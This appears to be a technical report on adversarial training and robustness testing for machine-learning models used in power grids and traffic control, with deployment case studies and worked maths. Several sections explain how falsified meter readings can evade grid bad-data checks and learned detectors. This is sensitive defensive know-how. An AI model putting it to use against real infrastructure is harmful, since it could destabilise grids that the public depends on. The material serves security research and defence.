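# Adversarial training and robustness testing for AI in critical infrastructure

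## AI in the operation of power grids and traffic systems

Adversarial training and robustness testing are two ways of protecting machine-learning models against people who tamper with their inputs. In adversarial training, developers use an attack algorithm to find altered inputs and train the model on them so that it learns to withstand them. In robustness testing, they run known attacks against the finished model and count how many succeed. Researchers developed both methods mainly on image classifiers in the laboratory, where mistakes are harmless, but grid operators and carmakers now use models whose mistakes could do considerable harm. How much protection such a model needs depends on its job and on whether a person or another system checks its output before it operates a switch or a brake.

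### How a grid stays in balance

An electricity grid stores almost no energy, so power stations have to feed in as much as consumers draw, second by second. The frequency of the alternating current, 50 hertz in Europe, shows any mismatch. If consumption runs ahead of generation, the missing energy comes out of the spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency drops with them. If generation runs ahead, the frequency rises. The textbook approximation for the first seconds after a disturbance is

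df/dt ≈ f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

Here f₀ is the nominal frequency, ΔP is generation minus consumption, and S is the rated power of the generators. The inertia constant H, in seconds, is the energy in the generators' rotating mass divided by S. With H = 5 seconds and a shortfall of 1% of S, the frequency falls by 0.05 hertz every second. Without a response, it would take about twenty seconds to reach 49 hertz, the level at which automatic systems in continental Europe begin to cut off customers. Solar panels have no rotating mass, so H falls as they replace conventional power plants, leaving less time to respond.

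Grid operators normally correct imbalances between supply and demand with reserve, which comes from generators or large consumers paid to stand ready to change their output or demand. According to Swissgrid (2026), the operator of the Swiss transmission grid, the usual reasons for needing reserve include inaccurate weather or consumption forecasts, short-notice changes at power stations and exceptional flows in the international network. Small deviations are normal. For larger ones, the operator can choose between products that differ in speed and price. Automatic frequency restoration reserve (aFRR) follows a control signal and is expensive. Manual frequency restoration reserve (mFRR) is cheaper on average, and replacement reserve is cheaper still. According to Swissgrid's project page *Optimizer Autopilot*, the control room uses mFRR first and keeps aFRR for critical situations.

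The operator has to buy reserve before knowing how wrong the forecasts will be, and buying too much wastes money. The Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator* explains that if there is too little reserve, a deviation from forecast can leave generation short of demand and the frequency unstable. Although a forecast doesn't control equipment directly, it determines how much margin the grid has when something else goes wrong.

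Operators also have to keep the voltage steady, and it varies from place to place. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that swings back and forth between equipment without doing net work. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a failure of voltage control. An expert panel, whose findings were published by the association of European transmission operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), found that oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and generator disconnections combined to raise the voltage and set off a cascade. Maturana and Blackburn (2026), reporting for Euronews, likewise singled out the system's inability to control overvoltage. The panel did not list an attack or a machine-learning model among the causes.

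### Where machine learning enters

The broadest official overview is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the hardware and software that run physical processes. In CISA's scheme, predictive models typically work in the layers close to the equipment, while large language models sit in the business networks above. The main functions in grids and road traffic look roughly like this:

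| Function | Input data | Output | Between output and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand and solar forecasting | Past demand, frequency, weather data, satellite images | Expected demand or generation, minutes to days ahead | Usually an operator, who schedules plant and buys reserve |
| Voltage control | Voltages and power flows at substations | Settings for transformers, generators and inverters | Conventional regulators and protection relays |
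| Dispatch of balancing energy | Forecast imbalance, reserve offers and prices | Which reserves to activate, and how much | An operator, or nobody at the moment of activation |
| Topology advice | Grid model, forecasts of injections and load | Which substation connections to open or close | An operator, who picks from several proposals |
| Anomaly detection | Sensor readings and network traffic | An alarm, or no alarm | An operator, who investigates alarms |
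| Traffic-signal control | Vehicle counts and queue lengths | Length and order of green phases | A conventional signal controller that blocks conflicting greens |
| Perception in vehicles | Camera, radar and lidar data | Position and type of objects, lanes and signs | Planning and braking software; a driver only in assisted driving |

A model's function also determines whether the EU AI Act treats it as a safety component, which is a part that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers health, safety or property.

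Claims about AI in voltage control are stronger than the examples given for them. A preprint, *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, states that reinforcement-learning agents (models that learn by trial and reward) "now regulate frequency and voltage in real time", but it names no operator that uses them. CISA makes the more modest claim that some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as spotting local anomalies, balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state.

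Anomaly detection can cause harm even when a person reviews every alarm, because the system may miss an anomaly and raise no alarm to review. CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss critical safety information if the AI misses it, and that false alarms also do harm by distracting them. Language models are starting to be used in alarm handling too. EPRI (2026), the electricity industry's research institute, offers a tool called aLLarMa that prioritises control-room alarms and answers plain-English questions about them. The tool takes no action itself, but its ranking affects what an operator looks at first. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

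A wrong output from a driverless car's perception model can do much more harm than one from a model that sets traffic signal timings. The signal model works through a conventional controller with fixed minimum times and an interlock that prevents conflicting green lights. While the interlock works, bad timings cause queues, which can dangerously delay ambulances. The perception model has no equivalent safeguard by default. If it misses a pedestrian and no other sensor detects them, the planning software will not account for them.

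### Three deployments

Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot, which went into operation in May 2025, is the least advisory of these systems because it activates balancing energy fully automatically. A machine-learning model trained on two years of past data forecasts the imbalance of the Swiss grid, and an economic optimiser then picks the mix of reserve products to cover it. According to slides from Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting* (2025), the tool handles 96% of activations. The slides also report a lower mean absolute error in the imbalance forecast than under the system operators who did the job before (51 megawatts, down from 81) and lower projected annual costs (198 million euros, down from 256 million).

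According to the same slides, the Autopilot activates about a quarter more of the cheaper reserves and over a quarter less aFRR, but counter-activations, which correct for forecast errors, rose by about a tenth. Swissgrid says the tool "can afford to take the riskier, but economically optimal path". These figures are the operator's own, and the cost saving is a projection. In a January media release, Swissgrid (2026) reported 22% fewer activations of secondary control energy in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024, and attributed only part of the fall to the AI tool.

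Swissgrid's tool began in May 2024 as decision support, but the control room hardly used it, partly because using it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate, then automated the step altogether. Operators now keep an overview and, according to Swissgrid, regularly check and categorise the results. Supervising a running system in this way is a weaker safeguard than approving each action. CISA's guidance, published seven months after the launch, advised operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

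In Great Britain, grid operators make decisions using solar forecasts from a machine-learning model. *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025), from the non-profit Open Climate Fix, announced that its Quartz Solar tool had gone live in the control room of the National Energy System Operator (NESO). The tool predicts solar output from live satellite imagery and weather data, refining its forecasts minute by minute. NESO uses it for everything from day-ahead scheduling to real-time control. Open Climate Fix claims that the tool is 2.8 times as accurate as NESO's earlier tools and halves large errors. pv magazine's *AI-powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) makes the broader claim that it halves forecasting errors in general.

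The forecast informs how much reserve NESO buys, so a person can review it before it affects the grid, but it isn't obvious how many errors that person could catch. An operator can compare Quartz Solar with the older forecasts, but NESO adopted it because the older ones were worse. *PV Nowcasting*, NESO's page on the underlying project, also gives its aim as holding less spinning reserve, which is plant running below full output in case it is needed. If NESO does hold less, it will have less reserve than before to cover a badly wrong forecast. The Smith Institute has also developed a machine-learning method for deciding how much reserve NESO should hold, and NESO has a project to help real-time decisions by predicting demand, with a stated level of uncertainty, from minute-by-minute readings of demand and frequency.

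The Dutch operator TenneT uses a purely advisory tool, described in *GridOptions Tool* by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, that proposes ways to relieve overloaded lines by reconnecting equipment inside substations. Its first version covers nine controllable substations in part of the 110-kilovolt grid. On the evening before each day of operation, it calculates power flows for a large set of possible configurations, including the flows after the loss of any single element, and narrows them down to about 20 to 30 strategies, from which the operator makes the final choice. The paper classes the tool as artificial intelligence, but it works by search and optimisation and contains no trained model. Adversarial training therefore does not apply to it, and it arguably falls outside the subject of this report. It does take power forecasts as input, so a manipulated forecast could still distort its proposals.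 Tools of this type are spreading slowly. NESO found them partially developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the USA, and described the technology as being at an early stage of maturity.

### Manipulated inputs and ordinary errors

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong or harmful output. The standard illustration is a stop sign with a few marks on it that a driver still recognises but a classifier labels as a speed limit. An evasion attack manipulates the inputs of a model in operation, while data poisoning manipulates the data used to train it. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise places poisoning during training and adversarial examples during use.

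An attacker could evade a solar forecasting model by corrupting its weather feed on the day of the forecast, or poison it by corrupting its training archive months earlier. A poisoned model could produce a wrong forecast even if every live input were genuine. With frequent retraining, the same false readings could serve both attacks. Swissgrid is considering a second model that learns from recent data, and in such a design, false readings from one month could become training data the next.

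Most failures involve no attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes attacks from design and implementation flaws such as inaccuracy. CISA similarly distinguishes manipulation from model drift, where accuracy decays because conditions no longer resemble the training data.

Swissgrid expected a clear case of drift from a new price system. Since January 2026, the system has given market participants a reason to hold a deliberate imbalance when this helps the grid as a whole. If the Autopilot activates reserve to close a gap and the participants also move to close it, the correction overshoots. The model was trained on two years of data from before this incentive existed, so it could not anticipate their reaction. Swissgrid says a model trained only on recent data would do better in those moments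 but worse the rest of the time, and proposes a further model that combines the two. The participants would be acting legally on their incentives, and none of the data would be false.

Accidents and attacks can cause the same wrong output, but ruling them out takes different evidence. A forecast's average error of 51 megawatts reflects only the inputs that weather and markets happened to supply. Suppose one input in a million would make the forecast wrong by a thousand megawatts. That input would probably never appear in an ordinary test period, and would barely change the average if it did. An attacker who can alter the inputs will look for that input and can use it repeatedly. Therefore, even a long record of good accuracy in normal operation is weak evidence of how the forecast will behave under attack.

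### Has anyone attacked such a model?

Researchers have repeatedly shown that attacks on machine learning can work on physical equipment. Vassilev and colleagues write that such attacks "have been demonstrated under real-world conditions", and cite cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. Because these attacks were staged to expose the weakness, they are little evidence of how often anyone would try one.

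The evidence for grids comes mostly from simulations and test data, and some of it transfers badly. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes how early studies applied methods from image recognition to detectors of false data injection, the manipulation of grid measurements to mislead the operator about the state of the grid. Pixels in an image can take almost any value, but grid measurements have to agree with one another under the laws of electricity, and conventional software checks whether they do. An alteration that hides false data from the learned detector may therefore fail this check or weaken the original manipulation. The report concludes that simple transfers of the image methods are ineffective, but adds that researchers have since designed attacks that also pass the conventional check.

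The publicly confirmed attacks on energy and transport have been conventional cyberattacks. *A Global Analysis of Cyber Threats to the Energy Sector* (2025) lists the attack on Ukraine's grid control systems in December 2015 and the shutdown at the grid company Ukrenergo a year later, both of which it attributes to Russia. *A Bilevel Optimization Framework for Adversarial Control of Gas Pipeline Operations* (2025) cites the ransomware that disrupted San Francisco's public transport in 2016 and the ransomware that halted fuel deliveries from the Colonial Pipeline in 2021. None of these attacks required fooling a machine-learning model. The energy-sector analysis also reports that attackers increasingly use AI in their own operations, which is different from attacking a grid operator's AI.

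There appears to be no publicly confirmed evasion or poisoning attack on a machine-learning model that a grid or traffic operator was using. This is weak evidence that such models are secure, because few of them had real authority before 2025 and operators have reasons not to disclose incidents. A successful attack on a forecast might also go unrecognised, since an operator who sees solar output well below the prediction will suspect cloud cover before an attack.

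## What robustness means and which manipulated inputs count

Before developers can call a model robust, they have to decide which manipulations it should withstand, because no model gives good outputs for every input. If an attacker replaced a solar forecast's weather data with figures from another continent, the forecast would be wrong, and no training method could prevent it. A poor choice of manipulations can make a robustness claim nearly worthless, and the choice is harder for power grids and traffic than for image classifiers.

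### The formal definition

Let f be the model and x the input before the attacker alters it. The perturbation set P(x) contains every altered input that the threat model allows, and A(x) is the range of outputs that would be acceptable in the real situation behind x. The model is adversarially robust at x if

f(x′) ∈ A(x) for every x′ in P(x)

For a demand forecast, A(x) might be every value within 100 megawatts of the correct one. For a detector of false meter readings, x could be a set of false readings that the attacker alters further to avoid detection. The only acceptable output is then an alarm.

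This is a demanding property because a single failing input in P(x) is enough to violate it. The acceptable range depends on x rather than x′ because falsifying a meter reading changes neither actual demand nor the correct forecast.

Researchers often use a more convenient definition of robustness, which requires only that the model's output stay close to its output for the unaltered input. This can be tested without knowing the correct answer, but a detector that never raises an alarm would pass.

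### Accuracy, noise, security and safety

A model with good average accuracy can still fail badly close to its training cases. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, studied a neural network that approximates the power flow equations, which give the voltages and flows for a given pattern of generation and demand. The test grid had 14 buses (nodes in the grid, each roughly a substation). The network's mean squared error averaged 0.0003 on the 48,600 training cases. Parker then used an optimiser to look for inputs on which the network and the equations disagreed. The error averaged 0.7 on the 87 inputs it found. In one case, changing the voltage at a single bus by 4% of its nominal value was enough for the network to predict an acceptable voltage elsewhere in the grid when the equations gave one well below the permitted minimum.

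Parker's inputs are possible operating states rather than false readings, so the correct answer and the acceptable range around it both change with the input. The result doesn't show that anyone could fool a control room this way. Parker suggests that adding training cases with voltages near the lower limit could help.

Robustness to noise is also much easier to achieve than robustness to an attacker. Suppose a model adds up readings from 100 substations, and each meter has an independent random error of about 1 megawatt. Most of the errors cancel, so the total is typically off by about 10 megawatts. An attacker who shifts every reading by 1 megawatt in the same direction moves the total by 100 megawatts. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) uses the term non-adversarial robustness for resistance to noise and to changes in the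 data. The price system that Swissgrid expected to upset its Autopilot is an example of such a change in the data.

From a technical standpoint, Nolte and colleagues treat adversarial robustness as one part of cybersecurity, which also covers keeping data confidential and systems available. If ransomware shuts down the server that runs a demand forecast, it makes no difference how robust the forecast was. (The EU AI Act divides the terms differently, using "robustness" for accidental faults and "cybersecurity" for deliberate attacks.)

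Safety also depends on how the model's output is used. A solar forecast that an attacker can easily distort may still be safe if the operator holds enough reserve to cover the largest possible error. But a voltage controller can stay within its acceptable range under every allowed alteration of its inputs and still damage equipment, if its developers chose that range for a grid with more conventional power stations than today's.

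### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. In NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025), an attacker may want to stop a system from working, make it produce wrong outputs, or extract private information from it. Adversarial robustness mostly concerns wrong outputs, and the direction of the error can matter a great deal. A solar forecast that is too high can leave the grid short of reserve, while one that is too low mainly wastes money, so developers could reasonably accept a larger error on the low side.

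Image research usually assumes that the attacker can see and change every pixel. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, argue that this is unrealistic for physical systems, whose sensors are spread over a wide area. They assume an attacker who has taken over some of the sensors, can't read or change the others, and must finish each alteration before the sensors take their next sample. In simulations of a power grid and a water treatment plant, they still found alterations that got past learned attack detectors.

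Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary even more. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has never seen the operator's model but can train a substitute on similar historical data. Attacks developed against a substitute often work on the original too. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows the detector completely but can change only sensors they have already taken over.

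Assuming that attackers have full knowledge avoids relying on secrecy, which is hard to maintain for a system that runs for years. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* points out that grid monitoring runs continuously, which gives attackers plenty of time to observe how a detector behaves.

Operators may also reveal some of this knowledge through explanation tools, which show users the inputs that contributed most to an output so that they can judge whether an alarm makes sense. Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, tested how attackers could use these explanations in smart-grid test environments, with models including those for detecting intrusions and recognising power-quality disturbances. The explanations reduced the attacker's uncertainty about what to change and made it easier to poison training data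 and copy the model. Sánchez Collado expects more people, including external auditors and system integrators, to see the explanations as operators adopt these tools to comply with the EU AI Act.

Hiding explanations from control-room staff would probably be a mistake, since staff can use them to see that an alarm depends on a single broken sensor. But if a contractor can find out that a detector relies mainly on three meters, the threat model should assume that an attacker knows it too.

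### Limiting alterations by size

The usual perturbation set contains every input within a fixed distance of the original. If δ is the vector of changes, the most common limit is

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

This means no single value changes by more than ε. Other versions limit the overall length of δ or the number of values that change. In images, a small ε stands in for changes a person wouldn't notice. Developers can also apply the formula to any model without knowing what the inputs mean.

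*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) made an early criticism that researchers often present defences against small alterations as security work, although the security case for considering only small alterations seems much weaker than the case for other possible rules. A real attacker has no reason to keep an alteration small unless a large one is more likely to fail or attract attention. Control room staff can't compare today's meter readings with the unaltered ones, because they don't have them. Software instead checks whether the readings agree with one another, which depends little on the size of the alteration.

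### Two meters and one grid state

Control centres use state estimation to calculate the grid state that best fits many imperfect meter readings. The residual is the difference between those readings and the ones the estimated state would produce. A large residual suggests bad data, because a faulty meter's readings usually don't match those of neighbouring meters. In false data injection, an attacker tries to distort the estimate without raising the residual.

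The problem appears even in a toy grid with a single state s and two equally accurate meters, one reading s and the other 2s. If the readings are z₁ and z₂, the best-fitting state is (z₁ + 2z₂)/5. The true state is 1, so the true readings are (1, 2).

| Readings | Length of the alteration | Estimated state | Length of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1.5, 2) | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.45 |
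| (1.3, 2.6) | 0.67 | 1.3 | 0 |
| (1.5, 3) | 1.12 | 1.5 | 0 |

Changing only the first reading to 1.5 is the smallest alteration in the table and does the least damage. It moves the estimate by 0.1 and leaves a visible residual, because an estimate of 1.1 implies readings of (1.1, 2.2). Changing the readings to (1.5, 3) is more than twice as large an alteration. It moves the estimate by half its true value and leaves no residual, because a grid in state 1.5 would produce exactly those readings.

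Suppose a developer tests a model with the limit ε = 0.6. The test includes the nearly harmless readings (1.5, 2) but excludes the dangerous readings (1.5, 3). The limit allows consistent alterations only up to (1.3, 2.6), but the developer chose that limit, and nothing about the grid stops an attacker from exceeding it.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, gave the general condition. They used a linear approximation of the grid, in which the readings z depend on the state x through a fixed matrix H, plus measurement errors e:

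z = Hx + e

The estimate is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The control centre suspects bad data if ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose the attacker adds a vector of the form a = Hc to the readings. The estimate then becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same residual as before the attack. If the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large c is. In the toy example, H is the column (1, 2), so the undetectable alterations are those of the form (c, 2c).

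An attacker who controls only the first toy meter can't meet this condition, because producing (c, 2c) requires changing both readings. But real control centres tolerate small errors, which leaves that attacker some room. With a threshold of 0.3, they could raise the first reading by about 0.33 and shift the estimate by about 0.07. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) extended the attack to exploit this tolerance in the journal version of their paper.

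Attacking a larger grid doesn't necessarily require manipulating many meters. In simulations of a 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that changing one state variable by a chosen amount took only 10 meters in most cases. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) also notes that undetectable injection generally takes coordinated changes to several meters, but that a few are sometimes enough because of the grid's structure.

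The linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids, where power flows follow nonlinear equations, but the attack has a nonlinear version. If h(x) gives the readings for state x, the attacker in the technical report adds h(x̂ + Δ) − h(x̂) to the readings, where x̂ is the estimated state and Δ is the error the attacker wants to introduce. The residual again stays the same, but the attacker now needs a good estimate of the current state as well as the grid's configuration, because the changes needed to produce the same Δ depend on that state.

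### Perturbation sets that respect physics

For a model that uses grid measurements, the perturbation set should therefore consist of readings that could get past the operator's checks. One way to write this is

P(z) = { z + a : aᵢ = 0 for meters out of reach, residual ≤ τ, operating limits hold }

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with three current meters around a junction. An attacker can alter the readings, but the current flowing in must still equal the sum of the two currents flowing out. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) applies a longer list of conditions to nonlinear grid models. The false readings must satisfy the power flow equations, stay under a residual threshold at each bus, conserve power within the region, preserve the exchanges with neighbouring grids and respect operating limits. Conditions like these rule out many small alterations but allow some very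 large ones. They also give developers better examples for adversarial training than a size limit does.

Operators may add a learned detector because false readings that pass the residual check can still look unlike normal operation. An attacker then has to get past both. Image-style alterations usually fail because they push the residual over the alarm threshold before they evade the detector often. According to the technical report, even attacks designed to respect the physics tend to weaken the original falsification more as they evade the detector more reliably. A developer who counts every missed alarm as an equal failure will therefore overstate the danger.

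Which manipulated inputs count also depends on which checks the operator runs. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) studied false readings generated by neural networks trained to imitate historical data. These readings can fit the grid equations too well, because the networks reproduce the predictable part of the data but omit much of the random meter noise. The conventional check, which flags only large residuals, caught at most 5% of them. A check that also flags unusually small residuals caught up to 99%, with a similar rate of false alarms. The tests were simulations of grids with 14 and 118 buses, and the paper does not cover attackers who adapt to the new check. The new check also would not help against an attack that adds Hc to genuine readings, because those readings keep the real meter noise.

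A realistic perturbation set can make robustness impossible. The readings (1.5, 3) may be falsified readings from a grid in state 1 or genuine readings from a grid in state 1.5. If the two states call for different actions, no model that sees only those readings can act correctly in both cases. Better training doesn't help, because the input lacks the information needed to tell the states apart. The operator needs something else to compare the readings with, such as a third meter that the attacker can't reach.

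### Road signs and traffic signals

The marks on an altered stop sign can be perfectly visible, because a driver may take them for dirt or graffiti and still stop. A limit on pixel changes is therefore the wrong constraint. A more realistic perturbation set would cover whatever someone could stick or paint on the sign, combined with all the distances, angles and lighting conditions in which a car might see it. Road signs have no equations like those for currents and voltages to define this set, so its boundary is a matter of judgement. For example, if a sticker covers the whole sign, a human driver would miss the sign too, so it's debatable whether the perception model has failed.

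Some traffic signal systems receive messages in which vehicles report their own position and speed. A controller might use these to give the next green phase to the longer queue. If eight cars were waiting on the main road and seven on a side road, false reports of two more cars on the side road would reverse its decision. One badly chosen green phase is trivial, but repeating the attack in every cycle could block the main road.

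Each false message describes a car that could easily be there. Traffic roughly obeys a conservation law, since cars that pass one detector should reach the next. But some park or turn off, so the law provides only a loose check. The controller responds sensibly to the reported queue, but it isn't robust by the formal definition, because the acceptable output depends on the real traffic. As with the two meters, the remedy is a separate source of information, such as a camera or a detector in the road.

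### Does such an attacker need the AI?

A sceptic could object that anyone able to falsify readings from a substation has better options than fooling a neural network. State estimation feeds the calculations that operators use to schedule generation and prepare for equipment failures. Adding Hc to the readings distorts all of these calculations, even in a grid that uses no machine learning. Someone with access to the control centre might instead switch off equipment. The publicly confirmed attacks on energy and transport didn't involve fooling a model either.

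This objection seems mostly right for models that use only the operator's own protected measurements. The main exception is a learned detector of false data, because the attacker does have to fool that model, and a detector that is easy to evade adds little to the conventional check.

The objection is much weaker when inputs come from outside the operator's control. Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledged in 2011 that their attack was hard to carry out, because many meters are in protected substations and the attacker needs the current grid configuration, which changes often and is normally available only in control centres. A weather feed or a road sign has no such protection. Attackers may also need less inside knowledge than before, since the networks that Liu, Wu and Liu examined generate false readings from historical data without a model of the grid.

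In 2011, Liu, Ning and Reiter noted that control-room staff usually take part in decisions and that experienced operators might notice something odd. Automation can weaken this safeguard. Swissgrid's Autopilot, for example, activates balancing energy without human approval, so an operator who would have questioned an activation may see it only afterwards.

For a particular system, it helps to ask what the same attacker could do if the model weren't there. A conventional traffic signal controller would also respond to a queue of nonexistent cars, so making a learned controller more robust might gain little. Someone with access to a stop sign could remove it, but that would mislead human drivers too and somebody would probably report it, whereas marks that confuse only cameras could stay up for weeks. False weather data would also cause errors in a simple formula for solar output, but roughly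 in proportion to the falsification. A neural network may react far more strongly to a small change, and a more robust model could remove that additional error.

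## How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters until its average error on past data is small. A small change to one weather value might make a solar forecast badly wrong, but if that change never occurs in the past data, ordinary training doesn't correct the weakness. In adversarial training, developers search for such changes while the model is still learning.

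### The objective

Training needs a loss function L(θ, x, y), which measures how bad the model's output is for input x if the correct answer is y. The parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts. For a forecast, the loss could simply be the size of the error. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training what is now its standard objective:

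min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S contains every alteration the threat model allows, so x + δ ranges over the perturbation set, and E is the average over the data. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the alteration with the highest loss for a given model and input. The outer part is the developer's problem of choosing parameters that make this highest loss as low as possible on average. Mądry and colleagues trace this kind of objective back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who began publishing on it in 1939.

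If the highest loss for some input is close to zero, no allowed alteration of that input can fool the model. Mądry and colleagues therefore describe this as a guarantee, but it holds only if the developers find the highest loss, and it covers only the inputs they checked. A forecasting model that withstands every allowed alteration of last year's readings may still fail on a small alteration of tomorrow's. The outer part is an average, so training can leave a very high loss on a few inputs if the loss is low on many others.

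### One training step

To train a model to forecast demand, developers take a batch of past cases, each with its readings and the demand that followed. They hold the model's parameters fixed and search for the allowed change to the readings in each case that raises the loss most. Then they calculate how the loss on the altered readings depends on the parameters, and adjust the parameters slightly to lower it. They have to search again for the next batch because the updated model may have a different weakness.

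The update treats the alteration as fixed, although an attacker would respond to the new parameters with a different one. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that a small parameter change that lowers the loss at the worst alteration also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here because neural networks aren't perfectly smooth and the search is approximate, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

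The search uses the gradient ∇ₓL, which lists how quickly the loss rises as each input value increases. Researchers had trained on adversarial examples before 2014, but finding them was too slow for the method to be practical. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

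FGSM raises each input value by ε if raising it increases the loss, and lowers it by ε if lowering it does. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, with an error rate of 86% to 90%. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely produce a difficult case.

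Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves the result back into the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. Similar iterated searches already existed, but Mądry and colleagues made PGD the usual choice for training. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they took seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point, with ε = 8 on a colour scale from 0 to 255.

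Projection is easy for images because the program can cap each colour value separately. It is harder for grid readings, because capping each one separately would usually make them fail the residual check. In the linear grid model, the developer can avoid this by searching for the state error c and adding Hc to the readings.

### Two forecasters and a gigawatt of reserve

Suppose an operator holds 1 GW of reserve and has two models that each forecast demand from the latest load reading and one taken an hour earlier. Forecaster A weights the latest reading by 1.5 and the earlier one by −0.5, which is the same as adding half of the recent change to the latest reading. Forecaster B averages the two readings, giving each a weight of 0.5. With genuine readings, A is typically wrong by 0.1 GW and B by 0.3 GW.

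In the example below, the true readings are 30.0 and 29.8 GW and demand turns out to be 30.2 GW. The attacker can shift each reading by up to 0.5 GW and wants the forecast to be too low, so that the operator runs short of power.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the true readings | 30.1 GW | 29.9 GW |
| Error without an attack | 0.1 GW | 0.3 GW |
| Most harmful readings (latest, earlier) | 29.5 and 30.3 GW | 29.5 and 29.3 GW |
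| Forecast from those readings | 29.1 GW | 29.4 GW |
| Error under attack | 1.1 GW | 0.8 GW |

The attack on A makes a slight rise in demand look like a steep fall, and A forecasts that the fall will continue. The resulting error exceeds the reserve, while B's error stays within it. If training selected between these two models by their worst error, it would select B. The operator's forecast errors would then be three times as large as A's on every day without an attack.

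For a linear forecaster, the worst error is the normal error plus ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

- A: 0.1 + 2ε
- B: 0.3 + ε

If the attacker can shift the readings by at most some amount below 0.2 GW, A is better even in the worst case. With a shift of 0.8 GW, the errors rise to 1.7 GW for A and 1.1 GW for B, so B's error also exceeds the reserve. Training would still select B because it only minimizes the worst-case loss, and the operator has to decide separately whether that loss is acceptable.

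The choice also depends on the shape of the perturbation set. Suppose a plausibility check forces the attacker to shift both readings by the same amount in the same direction. With a limit of 0.5 GW, A's worst error falls to 0.6 GW, while B's stays at 0.8 GW. A would be better with or without an attack, and a developer who trained against independent shifts would have given up accuracy without gaining robustness against this attacker.

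### When the search misses the worst case

The figures for the two forecasters are exact because a linear model's output changes at the same rate everywhere, so one FGSM step finds the worst alteration. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that one step also finds the worst alteration for logistic regression, a simple classifier that applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum.

In a deep network, the gradient can change as the input is altered. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significant non-linear behaviour even within small alterations, and more of it in the direction FGSM takes than in random directions. The alteration chosen from the gradient at the original input may therefore raise the loss much less than the most damaging one available. PGD can adjust its direction by recomputing the gradient at each step, but it can still end at a local maximum, where any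 small change lowers the loss even though a higher value exists elsewhere.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different alterations, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that restarting from another point rarely finds an alteration with a much higher loss, at least for searches that use gradients. The researchers acknowledge that isolated alterations with a much higher loss could still exist.

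PGD misses some failures in practice. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares PGD with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, on 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. One network classified 48.4% of them correctly under PGD but only 42.4% under AutoAttack, so PGD missed a harmful alteration for at least 6% of the photographs. If this happens during training, the developers see a low loss and no sign of a problem. Formal verification can calculate the worst case exactly for some networks.

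### Controllers that learn by trial and reward

A reinforcement-learning controller makes a sequence of decisions, and each one affects what happens next. It trains in a simulator, where it receives a reward after every action and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that bring high total reward. Wu and colleagues list five points at which an attacker can interfere: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself.

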